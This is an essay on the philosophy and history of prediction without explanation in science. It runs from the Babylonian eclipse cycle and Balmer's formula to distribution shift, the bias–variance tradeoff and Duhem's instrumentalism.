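# Prediction without explanation in data-driven science

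## What it means to predict without explaining

Scientists use models both to predict what they will observe and to explain why it happens. The two usually go together, but a scientist can forecast something accurately without being able to explain why it happens. Prediction without explanation is ancient. It matters more now because computers can fit predictive rules to very large collections of data, and many of those rules are accurate even though nobody can explain their results. Some statisticians, scientists and journalists have concluded that a good enough predictive model can replace a theory. Critics reply that theories serve purposes that predictive accuracy cannot, however high it is.

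Philosophers often use the barometer as an example. It measures air pressure, and according to the European Space Agency (ESA 2002), a rapid fall in pressure means that bad weather is coming and an extremely fast one means a storm. A sailor who knows this can take in sail in time while knowing nothing else about the atmosphere. But pushing the needle down by hand would not bring a storm, because low pressure causes both the low reading and the storm, and the reading has no effect on the weather. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the case in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* lists it under spurious regularities.

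Pushing a barometer's needle is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value rather than observing the value it has. Intervening does not always break the link between readings and storms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward imagines an experimenter who watches the real pressure and sets the dial to match it. Low readings would still come before storms, even though the experimenter had set every one. The link disappears only if the experimenter sets the dial independently of the weather, for example by drawing lots.

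A prediction is a statement of what people will observe in a given case, made before the predictor knows the outcome. The outcome may already exist, as when a doctor predicts the result of a scan that a colleague took yesterday. An empirical regularity is a pattern in observations that gives correct predictions whether or not anyone knows why it holds, such as the link between falling barometer readings and storms. An explanation is an account of why an outcome occurs that also lets us work out what would have happened under different conditions.

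That last condition separates explanation from accurate description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which can describe a species accurately without explaining how it came to look that way. In the encyclopedia's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Lauren Ross and Woodward give an example that does explain. A physicist can use Coulomb's law to derive the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The same law also gives the field that would result if the wire were bent into a loop or flattened into a sheet. The wire's color plays no part in the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field.

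A mechanism consists of the parts and processes that produce an outcome, and how they act on one another. When a storm forms, for example, air flows toward a region of low pressure, rises and cools, and its moisture condenses into cloud and rain. A theory is a broader, connected set of general claims from which people can derive many regularities, together with the conditions under which those regularities hold. Newton's mechanics is a theory because Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from it, as do many other regularities. A black box is a predictor whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. A predictor can fail to explain an outcome even if it isn't a black box. The sailor's rule is transparent, but it gives no reason why storms come.

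### Measuring how well a model predicts

Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters until its outputs match a set of known cases. A close match is a poor guide to how well the model will predict other cases, because a flexible model can also match chance features of the known ones. According to the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), the error on the fitted data usually understates the error on new data, sometimes by a large amount. The standard remedy is to withhold some data, called a test set, during fitting and use it afterwards to measure how well the model predicts. When the outcome is yes or no, the simplest measure is the error rate, the share of test cases that the model gets wrong.

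Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer on the coast has records for 1,000 days, each with a morning barometer reading and a note of whether a storm came before night. She uses 700 of the days to fit a rule of the form "expect a storm if the reading is below T". The rule makes the fewest mistakes when T is 29.6 inches of mercury, and is then wrong on 49 of the 700 days, or 7 percent. On the 300 days she set aside, the same rule is wrong 30 times, or 10 percent, which is the better estimate of how often it will be wrong on new days. If storms came on 60 of those 300 days, a person who never expected one would be wrong 20 percent of the time. The rule halves that error, which is useful but less impressive than "90 percent accurate" sounds.

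Now she moves to a town at 5,000 feet and keeps using her rule. Air pressure comes from the weight of the air overhead, and a mountain town has less air above it. The US National Weather Service gives a drop of about one inch of mercury per thousand feet, with normal pressures around 24 inches near 5,000 feet. Every reading is therefore below 29.6, so by her rule she should expect a storm every day. If storms are as common there as on the coast, she will be wrong on 240 days out of 300. Her error rate rises from 10 percent to 80 percent, four times that of the person who never expects a storm.

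Statisticians call this a distribution shift, meaning that the conditions in which people use a model differ from those it was fitted on. The two sets of conditions may be quite similar, as in the definition in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024). Shifts usually make predictions worse, although *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) also cites work in which a mismatch between training and test data helped. The observer could not have detected the problem from her test set, because all 300 days came from the coast. A low test error is evidence that a model will predict well for cases from the same source as the test data, and for other cases only to the extent that they resemble those data.

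With the theory of air pressure, she could have foreseen the problem before she packed. She could also have corrected for it by converting each reading into the pressure that would hold at sea level, although the National Weather Service advises caution with converted values at high elevations, where the effect of temperature can create pressure patterns that do not exist. Without theory, she could have recorded the mountain weather for two years and fitted a new threshold, but her forecasts would have been bad in the meantime. Or she could have used the fall in the reading, which carries over to new heights much better than its level does, but she would have needed some reason to expect this, from theory or from records at several heights.

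Researchers now use test sets for competition as well as measurement. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes how researchers build models on shared training data and are ranked by their results on the test set. Hardt also reports complaints about this method, including that years of competition over one test set favor models that exploit quirks in its data, and that results often transfer badly to the real world. The method has nonetheless spread from engineering into the empirical sciences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) dates its arrival there to the 2024 Nobel Prize for work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes.

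### Three claims of rising strength

The idea that prediction does not require theory covers several claims, and evidence for a weak claim is easy to mistake for evidence for a stronger one.

The most modest is that a predictor can be useful to people who have no theory of the matter. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, defend it with two imaginary decisions about rain. One official, facing a drought, must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. Another sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Write $Y$ for the rain, $X_0$ for the decision and $\pi$ for the payoff. The effect of the decision on the payoff then has two parts:

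$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The term before the plus sign is the direct value of the decision at a given level of rain, and knowing it requires predicting the rain. The term after it is the value of any change the decision makes to the rain, which is a causal question. Umbrellas do not affect rain, so $\partial Y/\partial X_0$ is zero and a forecast is enough. A rain dance could only have value by changing the rain, so a forecast does not help.

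Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies within the year. They fitted a model on 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on another 32,695. About 4.2 percent of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1 percent with the highest predicted risk, the death rate was 43.5 percent in the paper's table and 56 percent in its text, at least ten times the average in either case. They estimate that giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile procedures and redirect $158 million a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

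The model was built without a theory of why these patients die, but using it took some causal knowledge. The authors left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them, and they wanted a case in which the decision has little effect on the outcome. In the umbrella example, setting $\partial Y/\partial X_0$ to zero is likewise harmless because everyone already knows that umbrellas do not bring rain or keep it away. Prediction is enough for a decision when someone has good grounds for setting that derivative to zero, and a forecast cannot provide those grounds.

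A bolder claim is that a predictor can be more accurate than the best theory. This may sound paradoxical, since a true theory ought to give the right answers. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows where the paradox goes wrong. The expected squared error of a prediction is a sum:

$$\text{error} = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f)$$

$\text{Var}(Y)$ is noise in the outcome, which no model can remove. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form. $\text{Var}(\hat f)$ is the error from estimating the model on a limited sample, since another sample would have given a different result. A scientist who wants to explain tries to make the bias small, while one who wants to predict cares only about the total error and may accept a wrong form if it makes the estimates vary less between samples.

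Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a regression that estimates one variable's coefficient as 1, give or take 0.001, and another's as 4, give or take 10. Suppose the second coefficient really is 4 and the margins are standard deviations. For a new case in which the second variable equals 1, keeping that variable adds 10², or 100, to the expected squared error. Dropping it adds a squared bias of only 4², or 16, so the model that wrongly leaves it out predicts better.

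More data reduces the variance but not the bias, so this advantage is limited to small samples. Other advantages do not fade in the same way as the sample grows. Shmueli notes that a theory is seldom detailed enough to determine a single statistical model, and the quantities scientists can measure are imperfect stand-ins for the ones in the theory. So a model built directly from measurements can predict better than a theory that is correct but incomplete.

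Shmueli does not count this against theory. If a predictive model does far better than the explanatory one, theorists have something left to find, and if the two are close, there may be little. Few researchers in theory-heavy fields have made this comparison. Among 1,072 papers published in two leading information-systems journals between 1990 and 2006, Shmueli and a colleague found 52 empirical ones that made predictive claims, and only seven of those included proper predictive modeling or testing.

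The strongest claim is that accurate prediction makes theory unnecessary. The statistician Karl Pearson held a related view, that science is a shorthand description of experience. He wrote in 1911 that "Nobody believes now that science explains anything", a line quoted in Wesley Salmon's *Why Ask, "Why?"* (1978). But the strongest claim does not follow from the weaker ones. Even if a model beat every theory on every test that anyone has run, people might still want a theory for another purpose.

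### What explanation is supposed to add

An explanation may help people predict the effects of interventions. People want to control their surroundings as well as foresee changes in them, and Carl Hempel names both wishes at the start of *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). A barometer can help them predict a storm but not prevent it. Some effects of interventions can be learned without an explanation, however. A randomized trial can establish that a drug cures a disease while its mechanism remains unknown, as Ross and Woodward observe, and a black box fitted to the results of many such trials might predict the result of the next one. Knowing the mechanism also gives guidance about interventions that nobody has tried yet, such as a related drug or a different dose.

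Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. On Woodward's account, the trial result can already be part of an explanation, because it is a true claim about how changing one thing changes another. Many philosophers who study mechanisms require more detail. Carl Craver considers even the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse a mere sketch, because it included channels opening and closing in the cell membrane without specifying the molecular machinery that opens and closes them.

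Explanation is also supposed to help people know when a pattern will stop holding. Under Hooke's law, the pull of a spring grows in proportion to its stretch, but the law fails once the stretch is too great. An engineer who knows how the metal holds together can estimate the breaking point, which records of gentle stretches don't reveal. Newton's law of gravity holds over a far wider range but also fails where the effects of general relativity become important. Ross and Woodward use the term "invariance" for the range of interventions over which a relationship continues to hold, and they generally regard a more invariant relationship as explaining more.

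However, a theory can reveal the limits of the regularities it explains without revealing its own. Physicists had Newton's theory of gravity for more than two centuries before they learned from Einstein's where it breaks down.

The remaining candidate is scientific understanding, the ability to grasp why a phenomenon occurs and to reason about new cases without running the full calculation. Some philosophers think it is worth having for its own sake. Salmon considers Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that knows every regularity in nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment, and can therefore calculate the whole past and future. He thinks the demon's science might still be incomplete, because it could be unable to distinguish causal laws from mere correlations and know nothing of the mechanisms by which one thing produces another. On a smaller scale, sailors before Newton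 knew how the tides kept pace with the moon but rightly believed that they did not understand why.

A reader who cares only about results may not mind the demon's ignorance. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Heather Douglas gives such a reader a different reason to value explanations: they generate new predictions for scientists to test. She proposes judging explanations by how well they do this. On this view, understanding is valuable partly as a source of predictions, which raises the question of how much of its value would remain if the predictions came from somewhere else.

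The extreme version of that question is the oracle scenario, in which people get reliably correct answers from a source whose reasons they cannot understand. The physicist David Deutsch has used an imagined oracle to argue that prediction is not the purpose of science. Anyone who accepts the strongest claim, that prediction is all science needs to provide, would want nothing more from science if they had such an oracle.

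## Regularities that worked before they were explained, from Babylon to Bohr

Some of the oldest surviving written predictions in science are of eclipses. Babylonian astronomers knew that eclipses return in nearly the same order after 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years, which modern astronomers call the Saros. In *Eclipse Prediction and the Length of the Saros in Babylonian Astronomy*, Brack-Bernsen and Steele (2005) reconstruct the rule. Months in which a lunar eclipse is possible usually come six months apart and occasionally five. If a Saros has $a$ gaps of six months and $b$ gaps of five, then $6a + 5b = 223$. The solution with the fewest five-month gaps is $a = 33$ and $b = 5$, which gives 38 possible eclipses. An astronomer who spread the five-month gaps evenly and lined the pattern up with past eclipses could list the months to watch over the coming decades. The Babylonians were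 doing so by about 575 BC.

The rule still works for both solar and lunar eclipses. A Saros lasts about 6,585 days and 8 hours. A total solar eclipse occurred on August 11, 1999, and another occurred one Saros later, on August 21, 2017. The Earth makes a third of a turn in the extra eight hours, which is why the first eclipse crossed Europe and the second crossed the United States.

The eight hours are an average, and the true figure varies between about six and nine. One tablet has a correction for this that rises in steps of 20 minutes and then falls again over 18 years. *Babylonian Predictions of Lunar and Solar Eclipse Times* (1996) compares the surviving predictions with modern calculation. All 61 solar predictions match an eclipse that was visible somewhere on Earth, though often far from Babylon. The predicted times are typically off by just under two hours, and the comparison shows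 no sign that they became more accurate over the last centuries BC.

An eclipse needs a new or full Moon close to a node, one of the two points where the Moon's tilted path crosses the Sun's. The Moon takes 29.53 days to go from new Moon to new Moon and 27.21 days to return to the same node. The rule works, as Espenak explains in *Eclipses and the Saros*, because 223 of the first period last 6,585.32 days and 242 of the second last 6,585.36, which is almost the same. The small difference shifts the node by about half a degree each time. A series of solar eclipses begins when the new Moon falls about 18 degrees to one side of the node, so it should take about 72 eclipses to cross to the other side and end. Real series have between 69 and 87 eclipses and last 1,226 to 1,550 years. The longest Babylonian compilation covered only some 430 years, so nobody could have worked out from it how long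 a whole series lasts.

Greek astronomers explained eclipses as shadows within a few centuries of the Babylonian scheme, but a physical account of the Moon's motion came only with Isaac Newton in 1687, more than two thousand years after the scheme. Newton's account made more precise forecasts possible. Edmond Halley's prediction of the total eclipse of 1715 was one of the first of high accuracy, according to UNLV's *The Saros cycle and Edmond Halley*. Predicting the shadow's path to within a fraction of a mile requires a very complete understanding of how the Moon moves, according to Steel (2001) in *Eclipse*. Predicting only which months to watch does not, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin later used Babylonian astronomy as an example of forecasting without understanding.

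Planets were harder to predict. Around AD 150, Claudius Ptolemy of Alexandria modeled each one as moving around a small circle, the epicycle, whose center moves along a large circle around the Earth. When the two motions oppose each other, the planet appears to drift backward among the stars. In his model, Mars does this 37 times in 79 years and about three days, or once every 780 days on average. Mars was halfway through a backward loop in mid-January 2025, so the average puts the midpoint of the next one in early March 2027. Modern tables put it on February 19. Ptolemy's full model would have come closer than the average does, because it also set the Earth off center and let the speed along the large circle vary.

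Ptolemy gave the large circle for Mars a radius of 60 units and the small one 39.5. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun in the middle, and the small circle turned out to reflect the Earth's yearly orbit. Mars must then be 60/39.5, or 1.52, times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, close to the modern figure of 1.524. Astronomers had used that ratio for fourteen centuries without knowing that it gave a distance. Ptolemy's model of the Moon gave fairly good positions but wrong distances. It brought the Moon almost twice as close at some times as at others, though the Moon never looks twice as wide.

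### From Kepler's rule to Newton's law

Once astronomers had relative distances, they could look for a pattern in them. Johannes Kepler found one in 1618, after years of searching for musical harmonies in the sky, and published it the next year. If $T$ is a planet's period in years and $a$ its average distance from the Sun in astronomical units (AU), where the Earth's distance is 1, then

$$T^2 = a^3$$

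For Mars, $1.524^3$ is 3.54, and the square root of that is 1.88, which matches the 1.88 years Mars takes to go round the Sun. Kepler had ideas about a force from the Sun that pushes the planets along, but this rule did not follow from them.

Newton derived it 68 years later. Take a circular orbit for simplicity. The Sun, of mass $M$, pulls a planet of mass $m$ with a force $GMm/a^2$, where $G$ is a constant of nature. Keeping the planet on its circle takes a force of $4\pi^2 m a/T^2$. Setting the two equal gives

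$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,a^3$$

The planet's mass cancels, so every planet has the same ratio of $T^2$ to $a^3$. The ratio still depends on the Sun's mass, which Kepler's version hides in its choice of units. The Moon is 0.00257 AU from the Earth, so Kepler's rule would give it a period of about 69 minutes, but its actual period is 27.3 days. This is another distribution shift, since Kepler fitted his rule to bodies that orbit the Sun, and the Moon orbits something much lighter. Newton's theory makes it possible to calculate the difference in mass from this error. The true period is about 574 times the predicted one, and the square of 574 is roughly 330,000, which is how many times the Sun outweighs the Earth and Moon together.

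Newton's theory also corrects Kepler's rule where it seemed to hold. The planet pulls on the Sun too, so both bodies move, and $M$ in the formula should be $M + m$, where $m$ is the planet's mass. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the correction shortens its period by about 0.05 percent, or two days in nearly twelve years. Kepler's rule gives no reason to expect that a planet's mass matters. Researchers have since trained neural networks on orbits to test whether a model that predicts them well also learns Newton's law.

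### Gaps in the table of elements

Dmitri Mendeleev's regularity was less exact than Kepler's, but he used it to predict elements that nobody had seen. In 1869 he arranged the chemical elements by atomic weight and found that similar properties recurred at intervals. Where the pattern implied an element that chemists didn't have, he left a gap and worked out the missing element's properties from its neighbors. One gap lay between silicon, with an atomic weight of 28, and tin, with 118. Their average is 73, but Mendeleev also took other neighbors into account and predicted 72. In 1886 Clemens Winkler discovered germanium, whose atomic weight is 72.6.

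Mendeleev used the pattern to correct a measurement. In 1875 Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, which filled another of the gaps, and reported a density of 4.7 grams per cubic centimeter. Mendeleev had predicted about 5.9 and suggested that the sample was impure. Lecoq purified it, measured again and got 5.9.

Atomic weight was the wrong property for ordering the elements, and it put a few of them out of sequence. Cobalt is slightly heavier than nickel, although its chemistry places it before nickel. The chemists Gerhard Krüss and F. W. Schmidt tried to solve this and other problems by proposing a new element, gnomium, which turned out not to exist. In 1913 Henry Moseley's X-ray measurements gave each element a whole number, its nuclear charge, which was 27 for cobalt and 28 for nickel.

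Electron shells explained the periodic table in the early 1920s, about half a century after it appeared. Electrons fill shells around the nucleus, and chemical behavior depends mostly on the outermost shell. Silicon's shells hold 2, 8 and 4 electrons, and germanium's hold 2, 8, 18 and 4. Both elements have four outer electrons, which is why Mendeleev could infer germanium's properties from silicon's. Shells also explain why the table's rows differ in length, which Mendeleev had to accept without an explanation. Niels Bohr used the theory to argue that element 72, still undiscovered, would resemble zirconium and not the rare earths. Chemists then found the element, now called hafnium, in zirconium minerals.

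### Balmer's formula for hydrogen

Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, called lines. Four of them are visible, and Anders Ångström had measured them very precisely. In 1885 Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, reported that a simple formula reproduces all four:

$$\lambda = B\,\frac{m^2}{m^2 - 2^2}, \qquad B = 3645.6\ \text{ångströms}$$

Johann Balmer, a mathematics teacher in Basel, calculated the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible lines as $3645.6 \times \frac{m^2}{m^2-4}$ ångströms, where an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter. For the red line, $m$ is 3, so the fraction is 9/5 and the wavelength is 6562.08 ångströms. His paper gives no physical explanation for the formula, according to MacTutor, a history of mathematics site. The table compares his results with the measurements from his paper, as reproduced in *Balmer’s formula*.

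| $m$ | Fraction | Balmer's formula (ångströms) | Ångström's measurement (ångströms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (red) | 9/5 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 4860.8 | 4860.74 |
| 5 | 25/21 | 4340.0 | 4340.10 |
| 6 | 9/8 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 |

The largest error is about one part in 40,000. Setting $m$ to 7 gives a fifth line at 3969.65. According to a history quoted in *magic numbers of quantum* (2011), Balmer predicted this line and then learned from a colleague that astronomers had already observed it and others. It still counts as a prediction, since Balmer did not know the line had been observed. His formula fitted all twelve hydrogen lines then on record.

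Balmer died in 1898, fifteen years before anyone explained why his formula worked. Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, began with Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, in which electrons surround a small, heavy, positively charged nucleus. This model did not determine the atom's size. Bohr observed that Planck's constant $h$, which Max Planck had introduced to account for heat radiation, combines with the electron's mass and charge to give a length of roughly atomic size.

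In its usual textbook form the derivation has three steps. Electric attraction holds the electron in a circular orbit. Only those orbits occur in which the electron's angular momentum is a whole number $n$ times $h/2\pi$, and it follows that the energy of orbit $n$ is proportional to $-1/n^2$. When an electron drops from orbit $m$ to orbit 2, the atom emits light whose frequency is the energy difference divided by $h$. The wavelength must then satisfy

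$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = R\left(\frac{1}{2^2} - \frac{1}{m^2}\right), \qquad R = \frac{2\pi^2 k^2 m_e e^4}{h^3 c}$$

where $m_e$ and $e$ are the electron's mass and charge, $k$ is the constant in Coulomb's law and $c$ is the speed of light. Balmer's formula is the same equation turned upside down, with $R$ equal to $4/B$. His constant gives 1.0972 × 10⁷ per meter. The expression on the right, with modern values and no spectral line in sight, gives 1.0974 × 10⁷. Bohr's own constants were less precise, but *On the quantum theory of radiation and the structure of the atom*, one of his later papers, could still report close agreement with measurement.

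The 2 in Balmer's formula is the number of the orbit in which the electron ends up. Replacing it with 1 or 3 gives lines in the ultraviolet and infrared. Physicists had guessed this before Bohr, since others had followed Balmer with similar formulas, as the Linda Hall Library recounts. Helium was a better test. Astronomers had seen a series of lines in very hot stars and attributed them to hydrogen. Bohr attributed them to helium that had lost one of its two electrons. Doubling the charge of the nucleus makes $R$ four times as large, so a drop from orbit 6 to orbit 4 gives almost exactly hydrogen's red line. The small difference arises because the nucleus moves a little as the electron circles it, and helium's heavier nucleus moves less. Newton had corrected Kepler for the same kind of motion. The difference is between two and three ångströms, and it appears in the measurements.

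Bohr's theory failed for neutral helium, which has two electrons, and within about a dozen years quantum mechanics had in turn replaced his circular orbits.

### Two remedies without a mechanism

Doctors can change a treatment to see what happens, whereas astronomers could not move a planet. Some medical regularities about the effects of such changes worked before anyone could explain them.

At the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s, doctors and medical students staffed one maternity clinic and midwives the other. In 1846, 459 of the 4,010 mothers in the doctors' clinic (11.4 percent) died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with 2.8 percent in the midwives' clinic. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant in the doctors' clinic, noticed that its staff came to the ward after performing autopsies. In May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a solution of chlorinated lime. In 1848, 45 of the 3,556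 mothers in the doctors' clinic died, or 1.3 percent, the same rate as in the midwives' clinic that year.

Semmelweis thought that particles from corpses, carried on the hands, caused the fever, and he chose chlorine because it removed the smell that soap left behind. Most of the profession did not take up his method, partly because critics said the theory lacked scientific reasoning, and partly because he published his full account only in 1861 and quarreled with people whose support he needed. A result this large would probably have met less resistance if doctors had already accepted that something invisible could carry disease. By 1879 Louis Pasteur was showing colleagues the bacteria responsible. Doctors then used germ theory to extend Semmelweis's rule to instruments, linen and patients who had had no contact with a corpse.

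For handwashing, I think the doctors should have ignored mechanism and looked at the numbers. But demanding a mechanism, like demanding numbers, is a way of keeping out bad remedies.

 Bloodletting had an accepted rationale for centuries, and counting deaths is what eventually discredited it.

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and people took it for pain and fever for some seventy years before John Vane showed, in 1971, that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Aspirin permanently disables an enzyme needed to make them. Blood platelets cannot replace this enzyme, so a small dose affects them for the rest of their lives, about ten days, which is why a low daily dose is enough to reduce clotting. A few doctors had noticed before Vane's work that aspirin seemed to prevent heart attacks, but even after it, clinical trials were needed to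 establish that it did.

### The rule that missed Neptune

In 1766 Johann Titius added a remark on the distances of the planets to a book he was translating, and Johann Bode made it famous from 1772. In astronomical units the rule is

$$r = 0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^k$$

with $k$ equal to 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury gets 0.4 by leaving out the second term. The rule fitted the six known planets to within about 5 percent, provided that one skipped $k = 3$, where there was no planet.

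| Body | $k$ | Calculation | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus (1781) | 6 | 0.4 + 0.3 × 64 | 19.6 | 19.22 | 2% |
| Ceres (1801) | 3 | 0.4 + 0.3 × 8 | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1% |
| Neptune (1846) | 7 | 0.4 + 0.3 × 128 | 38.8 | 30.07 | 29% |

Uranus and Ceres were real successes for the Titius–Bode rule, since Titius and Bode knew of neither. Neptune, however, is far from the distance the rule predicts. Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to account for irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier had started from the Titius–Bode distance, and his final orbit was still too large, but the direction he predicted was right.

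Statisticians have disagreed about whether the Titius–Bode rule is a coincidence. Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, recount that Jack Good put the odds at between 300 and 700 to 1 in favor of a real law, while Bradley Efron, who compared it with a different kind of chance arrangement, got only 8 to 5. For a more physical comparison, Hayes and Tremaine placed nine planets at random, discarded every system in which two planets were too close together to be stable, and fitted a rule of the Titius–Bode type to the rest. With strict spacing requirements, the random systems fitted about as well as ours. Ours fitted much better only when they allowed the fit to include one gap and ignore three planets, exceptions that people had originally devised for our Solar System.

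They conclude that stable systems tend to be regularly spaced. If each planet keeps others out of a zone whose width is proportional to its distance from the Sun, tightly packed planets will lie at distances that grow by a constant factor. This partly explains why the rule came close, but it gives no reason to expect Neptune at 38.8 AU.

Astronomers have since tested the rule on planets of other stars. Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched for 97 planets that other astronomers had predicted with a general version of the rule. They found five candidates near the predicted periods and called the rule's predictive power questionable, although some of the missing planets may be too small to see or have tilted orbits. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications* (2020) defends the rule by pointing out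 that 900 randomly generated systems did not behave like the real ones that fit it. But Hayes and Tremaine would also expect this difference, since real planets' orbits are spaced apart. Turtelboom, Dietrich and colleagues (2024), in *Searching for Additional Planets in TESS Multi-Planet Systems*, checked earlier predictions for 52 systems and found that a looser approach, a statistical model of the ratios between neighboring periods, agreed best with the planets discovered since 2020.

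### Could anyone have told the difference?

By 1801 the Titius–Bode rule had made two predictions about unknown bodies, and both were correct. If distances were random on a logarithmic scale, the chance of two matches that close would be roughly 1 in 400. Many astronomers trusted the rule, and those who judged rules only by their new predictions had good reason to.

There were early signs, however, that the Titius–Bode rule was less reliable than Balmer's formula. Balmer's formula agreed with Ångström's measurements far better than different observers, whose values for the red line alone ranged over six ångströms, agreed with one another. The Titius–Bode rule missed Mars by 5 percent at a time when astronomers could get its relative distance to better than one part in a thousand from Kepler's third law, so it was known to be inexact from the start. It also needed special treatment for Mercury,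 and it had three adjustable numbers for six planets, while Balmer's formula had one measured constant and a choice of small whole numbers for four lines. *Mendeléeff, Bode, and precognition* describes how easily a rule of this type fits other short sequences. For example, it fit the gestation periods of ten mammals very well once the whale and the elephant were left out.

Precision alone would not have settled the matter. In 1871 George Johnstone Stoney pointed out that three of hydrogen's four visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32. He took them for overtones of a single vibration, like those of a string. The ratio is as exact as Balmer's formula and follows from it, because the formula gives the three lines frequencies proportional to 5/9, 3/4 and 8/9, or 20/36, 27/36 and 32/36. But the remaining line falls at 30.24 on the same scale, which is not an overtone, so the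 natural way of extending the pattern was wrong and the idea led nowhere.

The strongest reason to trust Balmer's formula was that others could keep testing it. It implied an endless series of lines, and hydrogen is the same in every laboratory and every star. Astronomers could test the Titius–Bode rule on only one known planetary system, which had few places left to fill. So someone in 1885 could reasonably have trusted Balmer's formula more than the Titius–Bode rule, without knowing whether a theory would ever explain it.

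### Does prediction come first?

These histories show that an unexplained regularity may turn out to have a deep explanation, but not how often, because nobody has a full list of the rules that scientists proposed and dropped. They therefore don't establish the lesson, popular with defenders of theory-free prediction, that theory will follow once scientists find what works. Textbooks teach Balmer's formula because Bohr explained it. Thomsen mentions in passing that previous attempts at a formula for hydrogen had failed, and few physicists could name one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists proposed 100 numerical rules, theory later explained ten, and textbooks kept those ten and one notorious failure. A student would see ten successes in eleven, when the true rate was one in ten.

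Some predictors did start with theory. Kepler needed the distances from Copernicus's model to state his third law, and Mendeleev needed atomic weights, which chemists had worked out with the help of atomic theory. In other cases, such as Neptune, Bohr's helium lines and hafnium, theory plainly came before the prediction.

Famous successes such as the prediction of Neptune are a selected sample, because similar predictions also failed. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, applied the same method to Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. He predicted a planet closer to the Sun, which astronomers named Vulcan and searched for over decades, but it did not exist. Percival Lowell similarly predicted a planet beyond Neptune, and in 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto close to the expected place. The prediction seemed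 to have succeeded until 1978, when the discovery of Pluto's moon allowed astronomers to calculate Pluto's mass, which was far too small to have caused the irregularities Lowell was trying to explain. Mercury's extra motion remained an accurately measured regularity without an explanation until 1915, when Albert Einstein derived it from general relativity.

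## How philosophers separated prediction from explanation, 1906–2003

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physics explains nothing and should not try to, though most physicists would say that Einstein explained Mercury's orbit nine years later. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem wrote that the sole purpose of a theory is to represent and classify the laws that experimenters have found, and that the only way to judge it is to compare its consequences with those laws.

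According to Duhem, a physicist builds a theory in four steps. She turns qualities into quantities, chooses hypotheses that connect the quantities, deduces the consequences and checks them against experiment. For example, people can tell that one body is as warm as another, or warmer, but they cannot put the quality of warmth into an equation. The physicist therefore gives equally warm bodies the same number and warmer bodies a higher one. This number is the temperature, and she can use it in equations without knowing what heat is.

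By explanation Duhem meant an account of the reality behind the appearances, such as one in terms of atoms. He thought that a physicist who offers one has to take a position on the ultimate nature of matter, and then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* describes, her physics inherits all the uncertainties of metaphysics. He also thought that explanations do not last. His favorite example was the law of refraction. When light passes from air into water, the angles $i$ and $r$ that it makes with the vertical before and after satisfy

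$$\frac{\sin i}{\sin r} = 1.33$$

so a ray that arrives at 45 degrees continues at 32. René Descartes explained refraction by treating light as a pressure that passes instantly through a subtle matter filling all bodies. Ole Rømer then showed that light takes time to travel, which ruined the explanation. Newton's followers preferred particles of light, and nineteenth-century physicists preferred waves in an ether. The law itself is still in the textbooks.

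### The case for theories as tools

Philosophers call this view instrumentalism, which holds that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe hidden causes correctly. The history of refraction is good evidence for it, since people who trusted only the law never had to retract anything. A demand for explanation can also hold science back. After reading Newton, Christiaan Huygens admitted that he had never thought of extending gravity from the Sun to the planets, because he was preoccupied with Descartes's whirlpools of invisible matter. Newton's law worked even though he stated it without any mechanism for the attraction.

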